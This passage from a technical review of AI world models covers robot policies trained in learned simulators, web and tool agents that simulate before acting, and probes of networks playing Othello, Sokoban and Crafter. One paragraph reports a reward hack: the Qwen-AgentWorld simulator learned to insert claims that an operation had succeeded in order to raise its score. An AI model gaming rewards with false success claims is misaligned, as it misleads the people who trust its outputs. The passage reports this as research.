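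The benchmark also included V-JEPA 2, but under different conditions. V-JEPA 2 couldn't take text instructions, so the team added a text encoder and fine-tuned the resulting model. For single-step predictions, people judged the images from generative models, while V-JEPA 2 was scored on the similarity between its own representations. These scores aren't on the same scale. PAN's developers created the benchmark.

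Meta's own tests made a more direct comparison, using the same kind of planner with V-JEPA 2 and with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia that Meta had fine-tuned on robot data. With Cosmos, the planner took about four minutes per action instead of 16 seconds, and it never completed the cup-moving task, which it completed in 80 per cent of trials with V-JEPA 2. This supports LeCun's point about the computation needed to generate detail. But the two models also differed in size, training data and much else, and this time V-JEPA 2's developers ran the test.

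Evidence from games favours reconstruction a little more. Zenke Lab's *New paper*, which announces Dreamer-CDP, reports that earlier Dreamer variants without reconstruction consistently did worse on difficult benchmarks. It presents Dreamer-CDP, which predicts only representations, as a way to overcome this. Reconstruction seems to be a dependable way to learn a useful representation when data come from a single game, but it is not the only way. A decoder also lets people look at the predicted pictures and check them, as Oh notes in passing.

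### Robot policies trained in learned simulators

In 2026, several groups trained robot policies inside video models and then tested them on real robots. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that had been trained to imitate human demonstrations, using camera images and a written instruction as input. A video model simulated up to 40 steps of the policy's behaviour, and the language model GPT-4o judged from the frames whether the robot had completed the task.

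The policy made eight simulated attempts at each task from the same starting picture. Each attempt received a reward of 1 or 0, and training adjusted the policy according to the attempt's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight fail, the method discards the group because there is nothing to compare. The starting policy must therefore succeed some of the time.

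The real-world tests ran on an automated robot station, with about 50 trials per task for the policy trained in the world model. Sharma and colleagues compared this policy with the original imitation policy, a policy that also imitated successful simulated attempts, and one trained by reinforcement learning in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator. The table gives real-world success rates in per cent.

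| Task | Imitation | Imitation with simulated successes | SIMPLER | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |
| Average | 28.5 | 29.3 | 45.0 | 67.5 |

The world model was clearly useful. Its policy hadn't trained on any of the four tasks, whereas the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of them. Imitating simulated successes hardly helped, so most of the gain seems to have come from trial and error in the model. The rewards also differed, because the policy completed tasks so rarely in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to give partial credit for progress. A better reward there might have narrowed the gap.

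*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested policies trained in learned models, both in a conventional simulator, RoboTwin, and on a real robot. In RoboTwin, policies trained in two learned models, WoVR and Ctrl-World, succeeded at adjusting a bottle in 67.2 and 70.7 per cent of trials. Across the benchmark, training in a learned model always improved on imitation but was less effective than training in RoboTwin. On a real robot that had to lift a bottle, the WoVR and Ctrl-World policies completed 25 and 30 per cent of the task's stages, compared with 10 per cent for imitation. The tasks and measures differ, so the drop from about 70 to about 30 per cent only roughly indicates how much performance is lost on a real robot.

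### Simulated success and real success

*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three robot policies on tasks such as putting a banana in a box, both on a real arm and in two learned simulators. Both simulators made the tasks look easier than they were. Training one simulator further improved its ranking of the policies but did not remove this bias. Each policy had only five real attempts at each task. If a policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its success rate over five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a general bias but not small differences between policies.

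Much of the bias comes from failures that the model turns into successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared four policies' results in learned models with those in a conventional simulator. The baseline models tended to show a completed task after the robot had missed its grip. The line that best fitted their predictions was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087.$$

A policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7 per cent of the time, but the estimate for a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost exactly right. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly eliminated the overall bias.

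A few false successes can do a lot of harm in training. If all eight attempts in a group fail but the model wrongly predicts that one succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5. This is more than each success gets in a group with two real successes, so the policy learns most strongly from the model's mistake.

The component that judges success can add errors of its own. In *PrimeSim*, a classifier checks every simulated frame, and an attempt counts as a success if any frame passes. If the classifier wrongly passed one frame in a thousand, independently for each frame, a failed attempt of 200 frames would count as a success 18 per cent of the time.

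When a policy learns to exploit a model's errors, the usual remedy is to collect real data from the states the policy now visits. *World Model for Robot Learning* describes several systems from 2026 that alternate between improving the policy in the model and correcting the model with results from the new policy, including its failures. This is the same loop as Dyna's, with much larger networks. It reduces these errors, but each round needs new trials on a real robot, which training in a model was supposed to avoid.

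### Better policies and optimal ones

These experiments compare a policy with a few others on chosen tasks. If the policies had the same data and differed only in their use of a model, a higher score shows that the model helped, but not that the policy is optimal.

In some cases, a better policy is known to exist. Experienced Minecraft players obtain diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4. The SIMPLER policy closed the drawer in 74 per cent of trials and the policy trained in the world model did so in 62 per cent, but with standard errors of 5 and 6 points, there is some chance that the two are equally good.

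Proving that a policy is optimal requires knowing an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. Solving the Bellman equation gives this limit for a small MDP with known dynamics, but nobody has calculated the best possible success rate for a robot arm putting an eggplant in a basket. A policy that succeeds 78 per cent of the time might be close to the best possible with that arm and camera, or a different grip might work every time.

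## Experiments with language-model agents that simulate before acting

A language model has been trained on enough text about websites, computers and kitchens to predict in words what many actions will do. For example, it can predict that pressing "Search" on a flight page will probably bring up a list of flights. A developer can therefore use it as a world model without training it on that page. The agent's state and each prediction are then written descriptions.

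Many language-model agents that simulate before acting follow the same pattern, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026). The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best action.

### One decision on a flight website

*SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a web-browsing agent, later renamed SiRA, that follows this pattern. Each part of the agent is the same language model, GPT-4o, with a different prompt. Suppose a user wants the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Los Angeles next Wednesday, and the agent has already filled in the form and pressed "Search".

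1. An encoder reads a text version of the visible part of the page and describes it in words. This description, together with a memory of earlier pages and actions, is the belief state.
2. A policy proposes the next action 20 times. Many proposals differ only in wording, so another prompt groups them. This might leave "select the 'Cheapest' tab", "scroll down" and "open the first flight".
3. The world model describes the page that each action would lead to. Its prompt warns that the action may fail.
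4. A critic reads each predicted page and judges whether the task is complete or at least on the right track. It repeats the judgement 20 times, which can separate pages that a single yes or no would rate the same.
5. The agent chooses the "Cheapest" tab, and an actor turns this into a browser command to click element 128. The agent then looks at the real page and starts again.

The world model can predict that the tab will sort the flights by price, even though it can't predict which flight is cheapest. That is enough for the agent to choose the tab over scrolling. The description can also leave out advertisements and other clutter, much as a JEPA can leave out ripples on the water.

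In the experiments, SiRA simulated only one step ahead, so it did not commit to a fixed sequence of actions. However, the critic had only a single predicted page from which to estimate how the rest of the task would go.

### What SiRA's comparisons measure

Deng and colleagues compared SiRA with BrowsingAgent, an open-source agent that reasons in text before each action. They also ran SiRA without simulation, so it carried out the policy's first proposal. The table gives scores in per cent.

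| Tasks | Number | BrowsingAgent | SiRA without simulation | SiRA with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight searches with 3 to 8 constraints | 90 | 0 | 14.4 | 32.2 |
| Questions that need several websites | 100 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| General web tasks | 100 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

The rise from 0 to 32.2 per cent on flight searches reflects SiRA's other components as well as simulation. Errors in operating the browser ended 93.3 per cent of BrowsingAgent's runs. SiRA's encoder, memory and actor reduced that share to 1.1 per cent even without simulation.

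*SiRA*, the project page by Deng, Hou and colleagues, calls the version without simulation a "matched reactive baseline". Simulation raised the number of correct flight searches from 13 to 29, which is the source of the reported figure of up to 124 per cent higher task completion. Both versions use the same encoder, memory and actor, so the gain comes from the planner.

But besides using predictions, the planner considers 20 proposals instead of the baseline's one, and it has a critic. If the proposals reduce to five distinct actions, one decision takes five predictions and 100 judgements by the critic. Isolating the world model's effect would also require an agent whose critic scored the proposals without seeing any predicted pages, which the experiments don't include.

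The planner seems to have helped SiRA reach an answer more often, though its answers were no more reliable. SiRA answered 15 of the 90 flight questions without simulation and got 13 right, compared with 35 answered and 29 right with simulation. The share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action also fell, from 44.4 per cent to 18.9 per cent. Comparing several proposals might break some of these loops even if the predicted pages were inaccurate.

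The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On general web tasks, simulation added four successes in 100, which could be chance. On questions that need several websites, it raised average accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only four answers matched the correct one exactly, versus three without simulation. Deng and colleagues noticed that SiRA did worse on these questions with newer versions of GPT-4o, perhaps because those versions respond differently to the same prompts.

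Two reasoning models, which produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, were also tested as planners without simulation. o1 completed only 1.1 per cent of the flight searches and o3-mini 3.3 per cent. On the project page, Deng and colleagues infer that more internal computation doesn't replace explicit simulation. However, GPT-4o completed 14.4 per cent, also without simulation, so a lack of simulation can't be the main reason the reasoning models did so badly. All these models are now old, and their absolute scores don't show what current agents can do.

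### How far ahead to simulate

WebDreamer, an earlier web agent, can simulate further ahead. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) describes how it alternates between two prompts until it reaches a chosen depth. One asks the language model to describe only what an action would change on the page, and the other asks it to imagine the next action from there. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* notes that WebDreamer's performance declined as this depth increased, and the main experiments used a depth of one.

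Compounding errors are a likely cause. The later actions are also guesses about what the agent will do, and the agent may choose differently when it sees the real page.

SR²AM, which Deng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, learns when to plan and how far ahead. At each turn, a single language model first decides in its written reasoning whether to plan. If so, it writes the plan there as a series of states and actions, such as the information it has now, the search it will run, and the results it predicts.

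Another language model created the training examples by reading the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, marking the turns that needed planning, and writing out the plans in this form. It limited plans for web questions to two steps because browsing is uncertain. SR²AM first learned to imitate these examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and the correct format.

Reinforcement learning increased the average length of plans by 22.8 per cent, while the share of turns with a plan rose only from 84.4 to 86.4 per cent. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3 to 14.9 per cent, so after training about 70 per cent of turns still had a one-step plan.

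Accuracy on a sample from 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research rose from 66.6 to 72.8 per cent during the same training. Longer plans may not have caused the improvement, because the training could have changed any part of the model's reasoning.

Before reinforcement learning, Deng and colleagues tested the separate components by removing them from the training examples. The table gives the resulting accuracy on 330 questions, each attempted three times.

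| Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.6 | 4,925 |
| Plans in ordinary prose, without the series of states and actions | 65.2 | 4,602 |
| A plan at every turn | 65.2 | 5,451 |
| Plans only, without free reasoning | 46.8 | 1,188 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning | 65.3 | 3,844 |

The second row comes closest to testing simulation, but its 1.4-point difference could well be due to chance. It also tests format, since a plan in ordinary prose can still contain predictions. The large drop came from removing free reasoning, which suggests that simulated plans are a poor substitute for it.

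Two comparisons on a smaller model favour the whole design more clearly. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter SR²AM answered 56.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for the model it was built from, and used 34.1 per cent fewer reasoning tokens. But only SR²AM had first learned from worked examples. When both versions learned from examples based on the same teacher, SR²AM led by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Even then, a different model had to fill in the teacher's missing reasoning for the ordinary version.

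These comparisons test simulation together with the decision about when to plan. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separately check whether the predicted states came true. The reward didn't depend on prediction accuracy either, so a plan could help by organising the model's reasoning even if its predictions were wrong.

### An exact simulator that agents misused

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction error by giving agents an exact copy of the environment, where they could try any action before taking it in the original. They tested nine models that can process both images and text on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes onto targets, finding a location in a house, and moving objects with a robot arm.

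The table gives averages over the four tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
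| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

Six of the nine models did worse, by 4 to 8 points, when they could simulate before acting. GPT-5 gained only a point on average, although its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent at pushing boxes. Performance fell further when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate.

On separate questions about images, the simulator was the video generator Wan 2.1, whose predictions aren't exact. GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

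An agent that uses an exact simulator well cannot do worse for having it, because the agent can always ignore the simulator. Whether a reasonably accurate world model never makes a policy worse therefore depends on how well the agent uses the model, as well as on the model itself.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons for success and failure. In the four tasks, agents often repeated actions in a loop or kept replanning without making progress. They also misread simulated results and lost track of the goal. When answering questions about images, they asked for vague simulations and then found the results confusing. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, even though simulating several alternatives could have revealed a mistake.

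Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but agents may simulate more when a task is hard. The forced condition is better evidence that simulation itself did harm. However, in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated step counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates every action once can take only half as many real actions. Some of the decline may come from this limit and not from poor reasoning about the simulated results.

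SiRA's results are compatible with these. Its program generates several options, simulates each one and picks the one with the highest score, so the language model never has to decide when to simulate or how to use the result. In the forced condition, the agent didn't choose when to simulate but still had to decide how to use the result. That study also tested only GPT, Llama and Qwen models that are no longer current, and newer models may use simulators better.

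### Simulators trained on digital environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes two models trained specifically to simulate. They predict what an agent will see next in seven kinds of digital environment, including command-line terminals, web search, software projects and Android phones. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions, and in the last stage of training another language model compared their predictions with the real results and rewarded the better ones. A simulator learned to raise its score by inserting claims that an operation had succeeded, so the team made part of the reward depend on automatic checks that such claims couldn't influence.

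The team tested the simulators on 2,170 real interactions, with GPT-5.2 scoring each prediction against what happened. The larger simulator scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it was built from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. Training had rewarded the same five qualities that the test measured, including correct format and factual accuracy, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to the scoring criteria.

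Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software projects. A model can often work out what a program will print from its code and the history so far, but not what a website published yesterday.

This is less of a problem when the simulator is used for training. The Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds for training search agents, each based on a database of invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. Training only in these worlds raised an agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting tables of facts from the real web. Training with a live search engine raised the score to 45.6.

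Training with the simulator worked better than training with the live search engine because the team had instructed the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search results, not because the simulator was more accurate. This taught the agent to open the pages behind the results. It went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained with the live search engine went down to 1.5.

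*WebWorld* describes another trained simulator, which learned from more than a million interactions with the open web and supports simulations of over 30 steps. Long simulations can be useful for training, even though WebDreamer's planning got worse when it simulated more steps ahead. If a simulated website lists a 200-dollar flight that doesn't exist, an agent can still practise finding it, as long as the simulation stays consistent. But the invented flight is an error when an agent is choosing its next click on a real website, because the agent needs to know what that website will do.

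Even when used for practice, a simulator may need information that the history doesn't contain. The Qwen Team used a simulator to train an agent to use software tools. When the simulator had no special instructions, the agent's success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5 per cent. It rose to 36.1 per cent when the simulator received a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and instructions to introduce errors and withhold some results. Because both things changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra information and how much from harder practice.

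Learning to predict environments also improved the agent. After this training alone, a smaller Qwen model completed 39.6 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 33.3 per cent. In turns where it wrote down a prediction, the prediction was correct 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent.

In one of these tasks, a mail server rejected messages to a mailing list because it didn't recognise the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would solve the problem, and it tried variations of this until it ran out of time. After the training, the model predicted that the server would check the recipient before the route, so it added the addresses to the list of known recipients, and the task succeeded. One would expect this if better predictions lead to better actions. But there was no comparison with a model that had received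 the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, which might also have improved its reasoning.

### Beliefs about what the agent can't see

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that agents also need to query a world model about the present. In their example, a car is about to change lanes and can't see its blind spot. A simulator may sample only futures in which the lane is clear, so the car moves over and hits another car. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a car is there, ten sampled futures will all be clear 60 per cent of the time.

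More samples would show that an action is dangerous but not why. Suppose half the simulated crossings of a bridge fail. The bridge may be either sound or rotten, with equal chances, and the agent doesn't know which. Or it may give way at random half the time. Inspecting it first is worthwhile only in the first case, but simulated crossings look the same in both. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a world model that keeps an explicit belief state. The agent can query this belief state in ordinary language and also use the model to simulate actions.

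In principle, simulation can be enough if the planner also simulates how its beliefs will change. But the objection applies to agents like SiRA, which start from one description of the present and look one step ahead. A critic that scores only the next state may undervalue a driver's glance over the shoulder, because the glance doesn't bring the car closer to its destination.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea with hand-built belief models for three text games. In ALFWorld, an agent has to find objects, such as a mug, in a simulated home. The model starts with equal probabilities for every possible location of the mug and updates them as the agent searches. The agent can query the model for a ranked list of possible locations.

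Kumar and colleagues report that access to beliefs improved the agent's performance and complemented simulation. But their ALFWorld simulator only checked whether an action was allowed, so the test doesn't compare beliefs with full predictions of the future. The list of possible locations also came from the game's rules, which gave the agent information it might not otherwise have had. The study doesn't show whether a world model can learn beliefs this accurate from experience.

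### Failures of the model and failures of use

Changing only the simulator can show whether a failure lies in the model or in its use. The Qwen Team did this with agents for OpenClaw, a platform for general digital tasks such as sorting email and managing files. After practice with an ordinary language model as the simulator, the agent scored 47.8 on QwenClawBench, compared with 47.9 before. With Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator, the score rose to 55.0. The lack of improvement in the first case was therefore due to the ordinary simulator. The wrong prediction about the mail server was also a failure of the model, and most of WebDreamer's decline at longer horizons probably was too.

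The agents in Qian and colleagues' four tasks had an exact simulator, so their loops and misreadings came from how they used it. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped Llama-4-Maverick, which consulted the simulator in almost every run and did 8 points worse than without it. It needed a better procedure for choosing what to simulate and acting on the results. SiRA has such a procedure written into its program, while SR²AM was an attempt to train one.

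The accident in the blind spot comes from the mistaken belief that the lane is empty, so it fits neither description. The simulator may correctly predict what happens when a car moves into an empty lane, and the driver may follow its advice correctly. Correcting the belief requires looking at the road again.

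## Inspecting trained agents for world models

MuZero, Dreamer 4 and SiRA have world models because their designers built them in. Many other networks are trained only to choose rewarding actions or to predict the next item in a sequence, but they may still form a model of the environment. Behaviour alone is guaranteed to reveal such a model only if the agent can handle a wide range of goals, so researchers also look inside the networks.

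### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from these numbers. With $h$ for the activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

$$\hat y = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from fitting the probe to examples with known answers, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To probe the robot at the fork, one would record its activations in front of many sound and rotten bridges, fit the probe to most of the records and test it on the rest. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of its own.

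An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the probe may have done the difficult computation itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that *probing* can recover anything computable from the input if the probe is powerful enough. If the camera image shows cracks in the bridge and the network merely passes the image on, a large probe could learn to recognise the cracks. Researchers therefore compare the result with probes on the raw input or on an untrained network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) also describes control tasks, which a probe can solve only by memorising the answers. If a probe does well on these tasks, its accuracy on bridges is weak evidence about what the network has computed.

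*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks can also encode properties they don't need for their task. To test whether a network uses a property that a probe has found, researchers keep the input the same and change the activations until the probe's output changes from "sound" to "rotten". They then see whether the robot takes the road. Editing the input instead, for example by adding a crack to the picture, shows what the robot's choice depends on, but not how the network represents it.

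*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* turns these checks into a definition. A world model inside a network is "learned" if no function as simple as the probe can read it from the raw input, "emergent" if the output doesn't already contain it, and "causal" if the output depends on it. The first condition is easy to overlook. Two successive photographs of a pendulum show how fast it is swinging, so if a network receives both, a probe may find the speed in its activations without the network having computed it. The definition covers only the present state of the world, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to later work.

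### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random games of Othello, each given only as a list of moves. The trained model's next moves were legal 99.99 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to change the probe's output for one square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Measured against that board, the new predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.

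Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. But *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) points out that later work found a linear one. The later work labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The first search had failed because it labelled discs as black or white.

### Future moves in Sokoban

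The Othello network predicts moves but has no goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that has one, which is to solve levels of the puzzle game Sokoban. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned without a model, from 250 million steps of play. Its network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move.

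Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from those numbers:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction;
- whether a box will be pushed off the square later, and in which direction.

The correct answers for the probes came from what the agent later did. The probes did far better than probes on the raw board, even though each received the activations for only one square. Together, their readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced the first one because the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the readings predicted its later moves better.

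They then tried to change the agent's route in levels they built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they added random patterns of similar size instead.

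| Layer altered | Agent's route | Random patterns | Box's route | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns varied greatly in their effect on the agent's own route, so some of them must also have driven it off the short route. Still, the probes' patterns worked much more reliably, and the agent had to find most of the long route by itself. This is good evidence that the routes in its activations guide what it does.

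### From future moves to dynamics

A plan can list future moves without modelling their effects. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for a model of these effects in the weights of a Sokoban network of the same design. They found grids of activations, each representing one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" grid for boxes means that a box there will go right. The weights copy this value to the next square on the right, where the push would leave the box. Walls produce negative values, which stop the route and spread back along it until another route can take over.

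Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights part of a learned transition model. Erasing what the 59 route grids had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 grids. Strengthening the weights that extend routes let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found similar weights in four more networks.

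This is much closer to dynamics than anything the probes found in Othello. But the network's design helps, because its activations are laid out like the board and it applies the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a second game, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

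Probes alone give weaker evidence about dynamics. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot policy trained by imitation. Its probes predicted how the network's representation of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the next state itself would have been too easy, because a scene hardly changes from one step to the next. Probes that used the inner layers always did better than probes that used only the input representation, and Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal world model.

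But the recordings show only what happened when the robot followed its own policy. If the network has already selected moving the arm left, a probe can predict that the arm will move left even if the activations contain no information about what moving it right would do. A planner would also need that information.

### What a value network tracks in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, edited the input instead of the activations. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. It learned by a standard model-free method that trains a policy using a value network, which estimates discounted future reward.

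Naderi and colleagues took situations from 10,000 games, changed one or two details at a time, and checked whether the value estimates followed the order the game's rules imply.

| Detail changed | Situations | Expected order | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | Highest with both present | 95.6 |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | Highest with both present | 87.7 |
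| Ripeness of a plant | 1,883 | Ripe above unripe | 99.3 |
| Visible water | 9,473 | Adds most when health and water are both low | 82.3 |
| Visible cow | 9,692 | Adds most when health and food are both low | 83.2 |

Random estimates would rank the right one of four versions highest only a quarter of the time. However, a network could pass the diamond test by adding one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe, without linking the two. The water and food tests are better in this respect because they check whether the value of one thing depends on another.

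The value network also relied heavily on a shortcut, in which a fuller inventory lowered its estimate of future reward. Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's possessions between early and late moments in the same game. In 89.1 per cent of games, the late possessions lowered the estimate at both moments. The shortcut usually makes sense, since each achievement is rewarded only once and the agent has no memory, so its possessions are its best record of what it has done. But it can produce estimates that conflict with the game's rules. The agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, yet adding one to a scene with stone typically lowered the estimate. The estimates also can't take account of places the agent has seen that are now out of view.

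In 69 per cent of games, the agent ended its life by walking into lava, usually when it was short of food, water or energy. Its estimate of future reward just before was negative in 72 per cent of these cases. That was reasonable, because losing health reduces reward and dying in lava does not. With an added penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements.

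Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value network has an implicit world model. The network clearly responds to several rules of the game, but its output is a single number that doesn't describe what will happen next. The tests also don't show that the agent's choices depend on the same information, because the policy chooses the actions, not the value network. All the tests used a single training run, and those for diamonds, iron and plants used only moments just before the agent succeeded.

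### Good directions from a bad map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that give excellent directions without a coherent map. They learned from routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Both almost always chose a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

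Proposing legal next steps is weak evidence that a network has a good map. In a game where two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the game makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests that look at longer continuations. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both, as it should. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations. If a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should accept it after that route and reject it after the other.

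They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 50 |
| Distinction (differences found) | 20 | 100 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99 | 99 |
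| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69 | 99 |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8 | 100 |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 74 |

A probe could usually recover the first network's location, but this didn't help the network once it left familiar routes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain these flaws. The second network still handled all but the heaviest detours well, so an incoherent map doesn't always impair navigation.

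The same tests support Li and colleagues' result for the Othello network trained on random games. That network did well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed as soon as the moves became unusual. Variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a related proof that training on many tasks can recover the hidden variables behind the data if the network favours simple functions, though the result is sensitive to the network's design.

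### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network builds on a world model when it learns something new. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

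They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

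The test is a little unfair, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. The orbits therefore contain little information about the planet's mass, which the network needed. But they contain information about its distance from the sun, so this can't explain why a formula would leave distance out.

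Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but had exactly the right set of legal moves. This resembles value equivalence, since the network keeps the information its original task requires and loses the rest. The result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, who tested whether the network's representation of the board affects its predictions, not whether the network builds on that representation when learning something else.

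In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why gravity was missing from what the orbit network had learned. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so before training, its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They trained new networks on simplified orbits, giving the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding noise to make the predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

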